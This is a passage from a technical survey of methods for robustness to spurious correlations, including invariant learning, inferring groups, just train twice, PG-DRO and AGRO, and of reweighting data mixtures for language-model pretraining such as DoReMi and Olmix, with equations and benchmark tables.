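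Wang and colleagues prove that when the index is independent of the label, an ideal extractor can make the index undetectable to the regression model without losing any information about the label. When the two are related, as when a disease becomes more common with age, full invariance again removes information about the label, as it does when label rates differ between domains. The approach also needs an index with meaningful distances. Camera numbers are arbitrary, but latitude or elevation might work.

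### How many domains are enough

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many domains, drawn at random from a population, a learner must see before it does well on nearly all the others. They assume that one classifier in the available class has an acceptable error, say 30%, on every domain. They do not require the features or the domains to be similar in any other way.

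The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, some classifier has error below the threshold by a margin $\alpha$ on every domain in the first part and above the threshold on every domain in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest such set. If it is large, a classifier can do well on all the domains seen so far and badly on many others, so the learner has to see more domains. The dimension is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the classifiers. It can be as low as 1 when all the domains are similar.

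The learner that achieves this minimises the largest error over the domains seen, as group DRO also aims to do. In this theory, more domains strengthen the guarantee. The shrinkage argument differs because it applies to methods that require features to look the same in every domain, which is a stricter requirement than low error in every domain. As in multi-group learning, the guarantee is of little use for large neural networks because their VC dimension is high.

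Dwork and colleagues also assume enough examples from each domain. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of the form

$$N \ge \frac{a}{K} + b$$

for the number of examples per domain, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the desired accuracy and the complexity of the classifiers. More domains reduce the number needed from each, but never below $b$. The total, $KN$, is at least $a + bK$, so it keeps growing.

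If $a$ were 10,000 and $b$ were 100, ten domains would need 1,100 examples each and 1,000 domains would need 110 each. A developer with 30,000 examples in total could then cover at most 200 domains. Zheng derives the formula from an upper bound on the error, so a learner may need fewer examples. The formula is still a reason to expect that accuracy could fall, even without an alignment penalty, in an experiment like the one with digits, where the number of domains grows but the total number of examples does not.

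## Inferring the groups from the data

Every photograph in iWildCam is labeled with the number of the camera that took it. Many datasets have no such labels, and labels for cameras or hospitals may still not capture the attribute behind the shortcut. Several methods therefore infer the groups, usually from the predictions of a model trained without group labels. Most are based on the assumption that this first model relies on the shortcut and so makes its mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails.

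### The invariance penalty

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), one of these methods, builds on invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to find features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Among examples with the same features, the proportion with each label must then be the same in every environment.

Checking this directly would mean training a separate classifier for each environment. IRM uses a cheaper test. It multiplies the model's output score $f(x)$ by a number $w$ and checks whether moving $w$ away from 1 would lower the loss in any environment. With $R^e$ for the mean loss in environment $e$, the training objective is

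$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda \sum_e \left(\frac{d\,R^e(w f)}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2 .$$

The second sum is the invariance penalty. For two classes, with $y_i$ equal to 0 or 1, the derivative is the mean of $(p_i - y_i)\,f(x_i)$ over the environment, where $p_i$ is the model's probability that the label is 1.

In coloured MNIST, the usual test case, the model has to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data.

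A model that uses only the colour is right for 85% of the pooled training images. Its best probability is 0.85, which corresponds to a score of 1.73 for one colour and −1.73 for the other. In an environment where the colour matches the label in a share $a$ of images, the derivative is $1.73\,(0.85 - a)$, which is about −0.087 in one environment and 0.087 in the other. A model that uses only the shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so both of its derivatives are zero. With a large enough $\lambda$, IRM selects the shape model, although the colour model has a lower average loss.

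### Choosing groups that violate invariance

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the same penalty to find the environments. EIIL has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, normally with ERM.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Adjust these probabilities to make the penalty as large as possible.
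3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

For $N$ examples and two environments, the second step solves

$$\max_q \; \sum_e \left|\frac{d}{dw}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),\, y_i\big)\right|_{w=1}.$$

With two classes, each example contributes $(p_i - y_i)\,f(x_i)$ to the derivative. This contribution is negative if the reference model classifies the example correctly and positive if it does not. The penalty is largest when no positive and negative contributions cancel, so the best assignment puts the reference model's correct answers in one environment and its mistakes in the other.

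On coloured MNIST, the reference model learns to predict the label from colour, so colour always matches the label in one inferred environment and never in the other. Shape still matches the label in 75% of examples in each. By the formula above, each inferred environment's term is 0.22, compared with 0.043 for the original environments, so the inferred environments give IRM a much stronger signal against colour.

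The table shows accuracy on the coloured MNIST test data and worst-group test accuracy on the other two datasets, in per cent. In the last row, the final method received the recorded groups.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.8 | 60.3 | 61.6 |
| EIIL | 68.4 | 78.7 | 67.0 |
| Recorded groups | 65.5 | 84.6 | 69.8 |

On coloured MNIST, EIIL beat IRM with the recorded environments by about as much as results varied between runs. On the other two datasets, Creager and colleagues used group DRO for the third step, and EIIL closed most of the gap between ERM and group DRO with true groups. They tuned the CivilComments models using worst-group accuracy on validation data.

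Because EIIL relies on the reference model's mistakes, Creager and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds when that model was only partly trained. They suspect that networks learn easy features such as background colour early in training.

### When the reference model learns the right feature

Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in coloured MNIST to control what the reference model learned. With more than 20% wrong labels, colour predicted the label better than shape, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the recorded environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM learned the shape and performed well, while EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every level of label noise when its reference model was programmed to use only colour.

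EIIL fails here because it separates the images the reference model classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. If the model uses the shape, it misclassifies the images with wrong labels. The shape then matches the label in all of one inferred environment and none of the other, while the colour matches the label in 85% of each. IRM therefore discards the shape as unstable and keeps the colour.

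### Two processes that produce the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this problem does not come from a flaw in EIIL. Their counterexample has two features, which can be thought of as shape and colour. In the pooled training data, they match the label as follows:

| Shape matches | Colour matches | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
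| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

Two processes can produce this table. In the first, the label depends on the shape and matches it 75% of the time in every environment. The colour depends on the label and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second process, the label depends on the colour and matches it 85% of the time everywhere, while the shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Pooling two environments of equal size gives the same proportions in both cases.

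An algorithm that receives only the pooled inputs and labels cannot determine which process produced them. Shape is the stable feature in the first process and colour in the second, so any model the algorithm returns will rely on an unstable feature in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises in general, not just for this table.

They also built a version of coloured MNIST for the second process. In this version, the shape matches the label in only 10% of the test images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

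| Training | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with recorded environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL relied on the shape both times. EIIL does well on the standard benchmark because the feature ERM relies on most there happens to be the shortcut.

### What extra information can resolve

IRM succeeds on both versions because it is given each image's environment. Lin and colleagues show that less direct information can be enough. Their method, ZIN, uses an additional variable $Z$ that comes with every example, such as the time or place of a photograph, and learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns examples to environments. It searches for the assignment under which separate classifiers for each environment would most improve on a shared one, while the model learns features that keep this improvement small.

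Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. The variable $Z$ has to meet two conditions:

- For the stable features $X_v$ and every possible grouping, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Once the stable features are known, the grouping must give no further information about the label.
- For each unstable feature $X_s$, some grouping must satisfy $H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) < H(Y \mid X_s)$ by a fixed margin, so that the feature's relation to the label visibly changes between groups.

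Under some further assumptions, ZIN finds the stable features if and only if these conditions hold. EIIL can violate the first condition because it chooses a group for each example separately and can use the label to do so. ZIN avoids this as long as $Z$ does not reveal the label.

In a simulation, a shortcut matched the label in 99.9% of cases in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, while the stable feature matched it in 90% of cases throughout. With time as $Z$, ZIN had a worst test accuracy of 85.4%, close to the 85.5% for IRM with the true halves. ERM's was 57.3% and EIIL's was 16.8%.

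The choice of $Z$ matters with real data too. In predicting land cover type from satellite measurements, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy on a new continent with location as $Z$, but 62.5% with climate variables. Climate helps predict vegetation directly, which violates the first condition. On photographs from CelebA, where gender was a shortcut for smiling, ZIN's worst accuracy rose from 47.6% with one additional attribute in $Z$ to 67.3% with seven. IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

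Environment labels do not help if the environments are too similar. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves this for a model in which the label shifts the mean of the unstable features by an amount that depends on the environment. If the shift is the same in every environment, comparing environments cannot separate these features from the stable ones. By the theorem, exposing every direction in which the unstable features can vary requires differences between environments that cover all those directions, although fewer differences can suffice when the variation has a simpler structure.

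### Falsity exposure and label balance

Even if the reference model relies on shortcuts, splitting examples by whether it gets them right may still produce poor groups. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that inferred groups must meet. Its analysis assumes that the shortcuts and the stable features are independent given the label.

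They call the first condition falsity exposure. If any part of the shortcut information has the same relation to the label in every group, that part must be useless for predicting the label. Otherwise the model can rely on it without increasing the invariance penalty.

EIIL can violate this condition when there are two shortcuts. For example, a digit's colour might match its label 90% of the time and a corner patch might match it 80% of the time, independently. When the two disagree, the reference model follows the colour because it is more reliable, so the model is right on the images whose colour matches the label and wrong on the rest. The patch matches the label for 80% of the images in each group, so the final model can keep using it.

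Chen and colleagues tested a dataset of this kind, choosing each model on data resembling the test set. ERM reached 54.5% on the test data, and EIIL with IRM reached 63.6%. Groups built from the true colours, and so free of the reference model's errors, gave almost the same result, 63.9%, so the problem was the way of grouping rather than noise in the inferred groups.

The second condition, label balance, requires the labels to occur in the same proportions in every group. Suppose a stable feature matches the label 75% of the time for both classes, and an image has the feature value that suggests label 1. In a group with three examples of label 1 for every example of label 0, the probability that the image has label 1 is 90%. In a group with the reverse proportions, it is 50%. IRM would treat the feature as unstable because this probability differs between the groups, even though the feature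 is equally informative in both.

On MultiNLI, the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one of the groups EIIL inferred and 0.17 in the other. The same evidence would therefore give odds about 17 times as high in the first group as in the second.

To meet both conditions, Chen and colleagues sort the examples by the reference model's prediction and keep splitting them until the prediction no longer helps distinguish the labels within a group. They then weight each example by its label's share of the whole dataset divided by that label's share of the group. On the digits with patches, this reached 67.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 70.2% when they formed the groups from the true shortcuts, and 59.4% when they deliberately distorted the balancing weights.

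### Groups that coincide with the label

Label balance is violated most severely when one group contains all the examples of one class and the other group contains the rest. An algorithm that infers groups can produce this split. Creager and colleagues describe a faster version of their second step, which sorts examples into bins by the reference model's prediction and maximises the difference in labels between the two environments within each bin. Splitting by label achieves the maximum in every bin. On coloured MNIST, splitting into correct answers and mistakes also achieves it, so the binned objective cannot distinguish between the two splits. The original penalty can, because it is zero under the split by label, where the contributions of correct and wrong predictions cancel within each class.

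For group DRO, grouping by label is harmless and may be useful, as the CivilComments results with toxic and non-toxic groups showed. For a domain classifier it is disastrous. If the domain $D$ is the label $Y$, then for any features $Z$

$$I(Z;D) = I(Z;Y),$$

and removing all information about the domain removes all information about the label. With two equally common classes, the best remaining accuracy is 50%. A partial match is also costly, because invariant features cannot be accurate in two domains with very different label rates.

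Aligning the groups separately within each class would not erase the label, but it would have no effect, because each class appears in only one group and there is no second group to align it with.

The groups EIIL infers cause a different problem for a domain classifier. In coloured MNIST, the two inferred environments differ only in how colour matches the label, so red and green are equally common in both. Neither colour nor shape reveals the environment alone, but together they help reveal it, because a digit whose colour and shape suggest different labels is more likely to come from the environment where colour and label disagree. The extractor could therefore hide the environment by keeping the colour and dropping the shape, even though shape is the feature it should keep.

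Giving the domain classifier the label as well would prevent this. Among images with the same label, all those in one environment are red and all those in the other are green, while the shapes have the same distribution in both, so hiding the environment requires removing the colour. Groups inferred from mistakes can therefore suit IRM, reweighting and alignment within classes, but not ordinary domain-adversarial training.

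### An adversary free to choose any group

A developer could try to do without inference and prepare the model for every possible group of a certain size. Picture an adversary that looks at the model's losses $\ell_i$ on $n$ examples and may choose any group that contains at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Training then minimises

$$\max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1 .$$

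The worst-case weighting gives the maximum weight to the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, so the objective is their mean loss, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If every real group makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data, no group's mean loss can exceed the CVaR, so the objective looks like a safe substitute for the worst group's loss when the groups are unknown.

The adversary, however, selects the examples with the highest loss, whether or not they share a shortcut. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, $\alpha$ is 10%, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the true class of every example. Its loss is 0.11 on examples with correct labels and 2.30 on those with wrong ones. The adversary's group then consists entirely of mislabelled examples, and the model is trained to reproduce the wrong labels.

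If the errors are random and the model cannot memorise them, it does best by giving each class a probability of one half. Any more confident prediction raises the loss on the wrongly labelled examples above $\log 2$, or 0.69. Even 5% wrong labels would be enough for this, because the adversary could form a group from them and an equal number of correctly labelled examples, making the labels in that group random. Group DRO limits the adversary to groups chosen in advance, in which wrong labels are usually a minority.

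In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) examined which examples CVaR training selects. On Waterbirds, with the $\alpha$ that worked best, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the selected examples, and this share kept changing during training. At some points the selection included only about 20% of all waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, only slightly above ERM's 72.6%. They conclude in the abstract of the conference version that such training tends to favour examples irrelevant to the groups of interest.

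### Training twice

Liu and colleagues' method, just train twice (JTT), selects examples only once. It trains a first model for a limited number of passes through the data, then trains a second model on the same data with several copies of each example the first model misclassified.

Instead of using group labels, methods that infer the groups assume that a briefly trained model makes most of its mistakes where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, one such model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these were only 19% of its mistakes, so it made about 250 in total.

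Many of the other selected images were also useful. Waterbirds on water were more than twice as common among the mistakes as in the whole dataset, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the selected set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every selected image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the individual images.

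Keeping the set of mistakes fixed also matters. When Liu and colleagues updated it every ten passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes.

JTT users still have to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies. Those examples can include mislabelled ones. Chen (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, removes outliers before the reweighting and reports accuracy competitive with or better than JTT's.

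### Probabilities in place of group labels

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier on a small set of examples with group labels to predict the shortcut attribute, such as the background. They then apply the classifier to the whole training set. Their method, PG-DRO, keeps the classifier's probabilities instead of assigning each example to its most likely group.

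Let $Q_{ig}$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and let $\tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}$ be the group's expected size. The model minimises

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\},$$

which is group DRO with fractional membership and the familiar adjustment for small groups. A landbird in front of a lake and some trees might count 0.6 towards "landbird on water" and 0.4 towards "landbird on land". Its probability for the two waterbird groups is zero because the kind of bird is known.

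This approach assumes that the small labelled set covers the relevant shortcut and that the attribute is easy enough to predict. With the same attribute classifier, training on group probabilities (PG-DRO) gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 88.6% for definite group assignments. With group labels for only 5% of the validation set, PG-DRO still reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA.

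The group probabilities measure uncertainty about which group an example belongs to. They add up to one, so they do not represent overlap like that in CivilComments, where a comment that mentions women and Muslims belongs fully to both groups. Ghosal and Li avoided the overlap on that dataset by using a single attribute, whether a comment mentions any of the identities.

The table shows the worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, that Ghosal and Li list. All the methods except ERM had access to validation data with group labels, and only group DRO had group labels for the whole training set.

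| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.2 | 47.2 | 66.4 | 58.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| EIIL | 78.7 | 83.3 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| PG-DRO | 91.0 | 90.0 | 78.9 | 73.6 |
| Group DRO | 90.7 | 88.7 | 77.5 | 69.1 |

PG-DRO does best on all four datasets, but it also uses the group labels most directly. JTT uses them only to choose settings, while PG-DRO trains its attribute classifier on them. Its lead over JTT therefore reflects extra information as well as a better objective.

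### An adversary with limits

*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) returns to the adversary but restricts the groups it can form. The adversary is a small neural network that assigns each example a probability of belonging to each of a fixed number of groups. Its inputs are the label, features from a pretrained model and from an ERM model, and the predictions of ERM models that were not trained on that example. Training alternates between updating the main model to reduce its loss on the worst groups and updating the adversary to change the groups so that this loss rises.

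This approach replaces group labels with the assumption that harmful mistakes follow a pattern that a small network can recognise from these inputs. Scattered labelling errors are harder to collect into a group than under CVaR, because the adversary cannot pick examples one by one. This protection is incomplete because the adversary receives both the prediction and the label, and a confident prediction that contradicts the label suggests that the label is wrong.

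The search also needs a good starting point. If it starts randomly, the adversary can put every example in the same group, which turns the objective back into ERM. Paranjape and colleagues start the search from clusters of the ERM model's features and errors.

AGRO uses no group labels to choose among trained models either. It selects the model that performs best on the worst groups the adversary has found. Paranjape and colleagues chose the JTT models similarly, by their results on validation errors. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for one previously known difficult group in each dataset.

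| Training | Waterbirds on land | Blond men | Toxic comments mentioning Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.2 | 39.6 | 58.3 |
| JTT | 83.5 | 75.8 | 40.7 |
| AGRO | 96.2 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | 97.7 | 86.8 | 71.7 |

These models use newer pretrained networks than the earlier experiments, so their figures can't be compared with those in the previous table. With these networks, ERM alone correctly classifies 90.2% of the waterbirds on land. Within this table, AGRO improved on ERM for all three groups, but JTT without group labels did worse than ERM for two of them.

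People could partly recognise the groups that AGRO found. After seeing four examples from a group, annotators correctly chose which of two other examples belonged to it 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One group from MultiNLI consisted of contradictions in which the two sentences contain antonyms, a pattern that the usual partition by negation does not cover.

The three methods differ in what they assume and in how much they still depend on labelled groups:

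| Method | Assumption in place of training group labels | Group labels in validation data |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | an early model's mistakes reveal where the shortcut fails | yes, to choose settings |
| PG-DRO | a small labelled set is enough to predict the attribute | yes, to train the attribute classifier and choose settings |
| AGRO | harmful mistakes form recognisable patterns | no |

### Choosing a model without group labels

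Much of the success of methods that train without group labels comes from having group labels in the validation data. Liu and colleagues chose settings for each method twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracy in per cent. Learning from failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that the biased model does poorly on.

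| Method | Waterbirds, by average | Waterbirds, by worst group | CelebA, by average | CelebA, by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without group labels for this choice, none of the three beat Liu and colleagues' ERM models, which had been tuned with group labels and reached 72.6% and 47.2%. This agrees with what Idrissi and colleagues found for methods that use groups in training. Selecting by average accuracy tended to favour weaker regularisation and longer training, which let the model fit the rare examples without learning a better rule.

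The validation set can be small. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the usual set, or 119 images, though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. Knowing or suspecting the shortcut is harder, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult in practice. A developer who picks the wrong attribute can end up selecting a worse model, as happened with JTT in experiments by Alloula and colleagues.

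Recent comparisons still rely on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally but does not show how they would perform for a developer who has no group labels at all. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) proposes using the model's own uncertainty instead of group labels to detect shortcuts, which assumes that uncertainty reliably indicates shortcuts.

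Inferred labels can also replace true group labels in methods such as group DRO and DFR. In their 2026 comparison, Delzer and Bender inferred the labels with SpRAy, which clusters explanations of a model's predictions. The methods usually corrected models less effectively with these labels than with the true ones. The inferred labels were considerably less accurate on the more realistic datasets than on a simple artificial dataset of squares.

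Alavi tested JTT again in November 2026, alongside ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that uses validation data with class labels but no group labels. Spawrious is a benchmark in which the background predicts the class. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, easier pairing | Spawrious, harder pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
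| JTT | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |

JTT's 49.8% on CelebA is far below the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues reported. Alavi trained all the methods with the same optimiser and kept the model from the last pass through the data. JTT is very sensitive to its settings, so these choices may explain part of the difference. ShortcutProbe came close to group DRO on Waterbirds and beat it on UrbanCars, but neither ShortcutProbe nor JTT did better than ERM on Spawrious.

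## Weighting sources and clusters in language-model pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens from web pages, books, code and other sources. Developers have to decide how much of each source to include. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) formulates this decision as group reweighting. The groups in pretraining are very large, and algorithms often construct them.

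### Source weights from a small model

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose weights for the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and ArXiv. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, using each source's excess loss over the reference model in place of its loss.
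3. Average the group weights over the whole proxy run.
4. Train a large model, with 8 billion parameters, in the ordinary way on text sampled according to the averaged weights.

The excess loss of source $i$ is

$$\lambda_i = \text{mean over tokens from } i \text{ of } \max(\ell_{\text{proxy}} - \ell_{\text{ref}},\, 0).$$

Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.2 on every token of one source, where the reference model has 3.0, and a loss of 2.5 on every token of another, where the reference model has 1.9. With a step size of 1, the group DRO update multiplies the first weight by 1.22 and the second by 1.82 before rescaling. The second source's weight grows more, even though its loss is lower, because the proxy has more left to learn from it. Subtracting the reference loss keeps noisy text from getting most of the weight, as happened to the mislabelled group in the experiment by Piratla and colleagues.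 When Xie and colleagues used the plain loss instead, the resulting model did worse on all 22 sources than one trained on the default mixture.

Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. The large model averaged 26.6% accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, compared with 20.0% for a model trained on the default mixture. It reached that model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was also lower on every source, even ArXiv, whose share of the data fell from 10.5% to 0.4%.

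A toy example from the same paper, with three sources and three words, shows how a model can improve on every source at once. The first source always produces the same word, the second produces the words with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the third produces all three equally often. The model initially gives all words equal probability, so it needs no data from the third source and little from the first. The method gave the sources weights of 39%, 61% and 0%, and the resulting model was better than one trained with equal weights.

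The effect was smaller on a dataset with only eight sources. After a second round that started from the first round's source weights, the large model did about as well as one trained with source weights tuned on the evaluation tasks.

### How stable the source weights are

The weights depend heavily on the size of the proxy. The table gives percentage shares of the training data for some of the Pile's sources.

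| Source | Default | 280-million proxy | 1-billion proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 | 14.6 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| ArXiv | 10.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The large model reached 22.4% accuracy with the source weights from the bigger proxy, which was better than with the default weights but about four points lower than with those from the smaller proxy. Xie and colleagues suggest that there may be several locally optimal mixtures. They also suspect that group DRO trains larger models less well. Their 1-billion-parameter proxy did worse on all 22 sources than a model of the same size trained on the default mixture, although the source weights it produced were still useful for training other models.

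The length of the proxy run also affects the average weights. The weights changed quickly at first and settled after about 50,000 of the 200,000 steps, so a shorter run would give the early values more influence. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) raises a related problem with compute, since the optimisation may have to process much of the corpus before the mixture is stable.

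In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi with equal weights on six combinations of two to seven sources, using models with 160 million parameters. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the mean loss per token), averaged over the sources. DoReMi gave lower perplexity than equal weights on three combinations and higher perplexity on the other three. On Common Crawl, GitHub and Wikipedia together, its perplexity was 48.5, compared with 41.6 for equal weights. None of the other existing methods they tested beat equal weights on all six combinations either.

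They attribute this to DoReMi's update treating each source as if training on it lowered the loss only on that source. Text from one source can also help with another. Their method estimates these cross-effects during training. It beat equal weights on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points. The comparison somewhat disadvantages DoReMi because DoReMi aims to reduce the largest excess loss rather than average perplexity.

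### Searching with many small models

Much of the later work replaces group DRO with regression. *RegMix* (2024) trains many small models on different random mixtures of Pile sources. ArXiv, for example, supplied 42% of the text in one mixture and 3% in another. A regression then predicts performance from the mixture weights, and the developer trains the large model on the mixture with the best predicted performance. The developer can choose any measure of performance, but the method has no built-in protection for the worst group.

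Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, studied how to set up such a search while developing the Olmo 3 language models. They fitted a separate formula for each of 52 tasks,

$$\text{loss on the task} = c + \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j p_j\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of group $j$, and the search estimates $c$ and the $a_j$. They found that the number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of groups $m$, and recommend at least $3(m+1)$. That means 75 small models for 24 groups and 1,731 for 576. The second figure is an extrapolation, because they tested the rule on 6 to 24 groups.

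The small models must also rank mixtures in nearly the same order as large ones. Rankings from models with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation above 0.89 with those from 1-billion-parameter models, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters.

Finally, the search must limit repetition. If code makes up 5% of the available text and the chosen mixture is 40% code, a training run as long as the corpus would go through the code eight times. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore limit each group's weight so that no text appears more than four times.

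### Topics and formats

Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, now supplies most pretraining text, so source labels leave most of the data in one group. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) divided a 200-billion-token Common Crawl corpus once by topic, with 24 categories such as health and politics, and once by format, with 24 categories such as tutorials, news and academic writing. They refined the categories by hand, had a large language model label sample pages, and trained small classifiers on those labels to categorize the whole corpus.

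For each partition, they trained 512 models with 50 million parameters and searched for the mixture that did best on each of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The mixtures chosen for MMLU gave more weight to science, history and academic writing, while those chosen for HellaSwag gave more weight to home and hobbies, fashion and tutorials.

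Crossing the two partitions gives 576 pairs, which they considered too many to search directly. They multiplied the separately chosen weights instead:

$$P(\text{topic}, \text{format}) = P(\text{topic}) \cdot P(\text{format}).$$

They justify this by the weak relation between topic and format in the corpus. The normalised mutual information is about 0.10, on a scale from 0 for independent groupings to 1 for identical ones. But some topic-format pairs are closely related. Suppose 10% of pages were about software, 5% were documentation and 3% were both. Even if both searches left their weights unchanged, multiplying them would cut software documentation from 3% of the data to 0.5%.

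The rule also assumes that a topic's value does not depend on the format, and the mutual information cannot test this assumption. If scientific articles and cooking tutorials improve the target tasks, scientific tutorials and cooking articles do not, and all four are equally common, then half the text on each topic is useful, and so is half the text in each format. Neither the topic search nor the format search would then change the weights. Separate site and season classifiers miss the bait in wildlife photographs for the same reason.

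Wettig and colleagues tested the mixtures by training models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. They also compared the mixtures with two quality filters, which score individual pages and keep the best. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data selection | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus proportions | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| 24 clusters | 31.8 | 59.4 | 53.2 |
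| 24 formats | 31.7 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| 24 topics | 31.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Topics and formats | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, topics and formats | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| DCLM-fasttext filter, topics and formats | 33.8 | 63.1 | 56.1 |

Combining topics and formats worked better than using either alone, so the product rule was good enough to be useful. The combination performed better than one of the filters and worse than the other. The best results came from using the mixture to set how much text to take from each topic-format pair and a filter to choose the pages. The topic mixture raised the average by 2.1 points but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, one of the two tasks it was meant to improve.

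Wettig and colleagues tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from group proportions. They copied each filter's mixture of topics and formats but drew pages at random within each topic-format pair. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. Most of DCLM-fasttext's benefit therefore came from choosing pages within groups, which group weights cannot do.

### Clusters instead of categories

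The clusters in the table come from k-means, an algorithm that groups pages whose embeddings (numerical summaries of their content) are close together. They mostly reproduced the topics, with a normalised mutual information of 0.46 with the topics and 0.13 with the formats. Using 576 clusters hardly changed these figures. A developer relying on clustering would largely have missed the formats, even though weighting by format helped.

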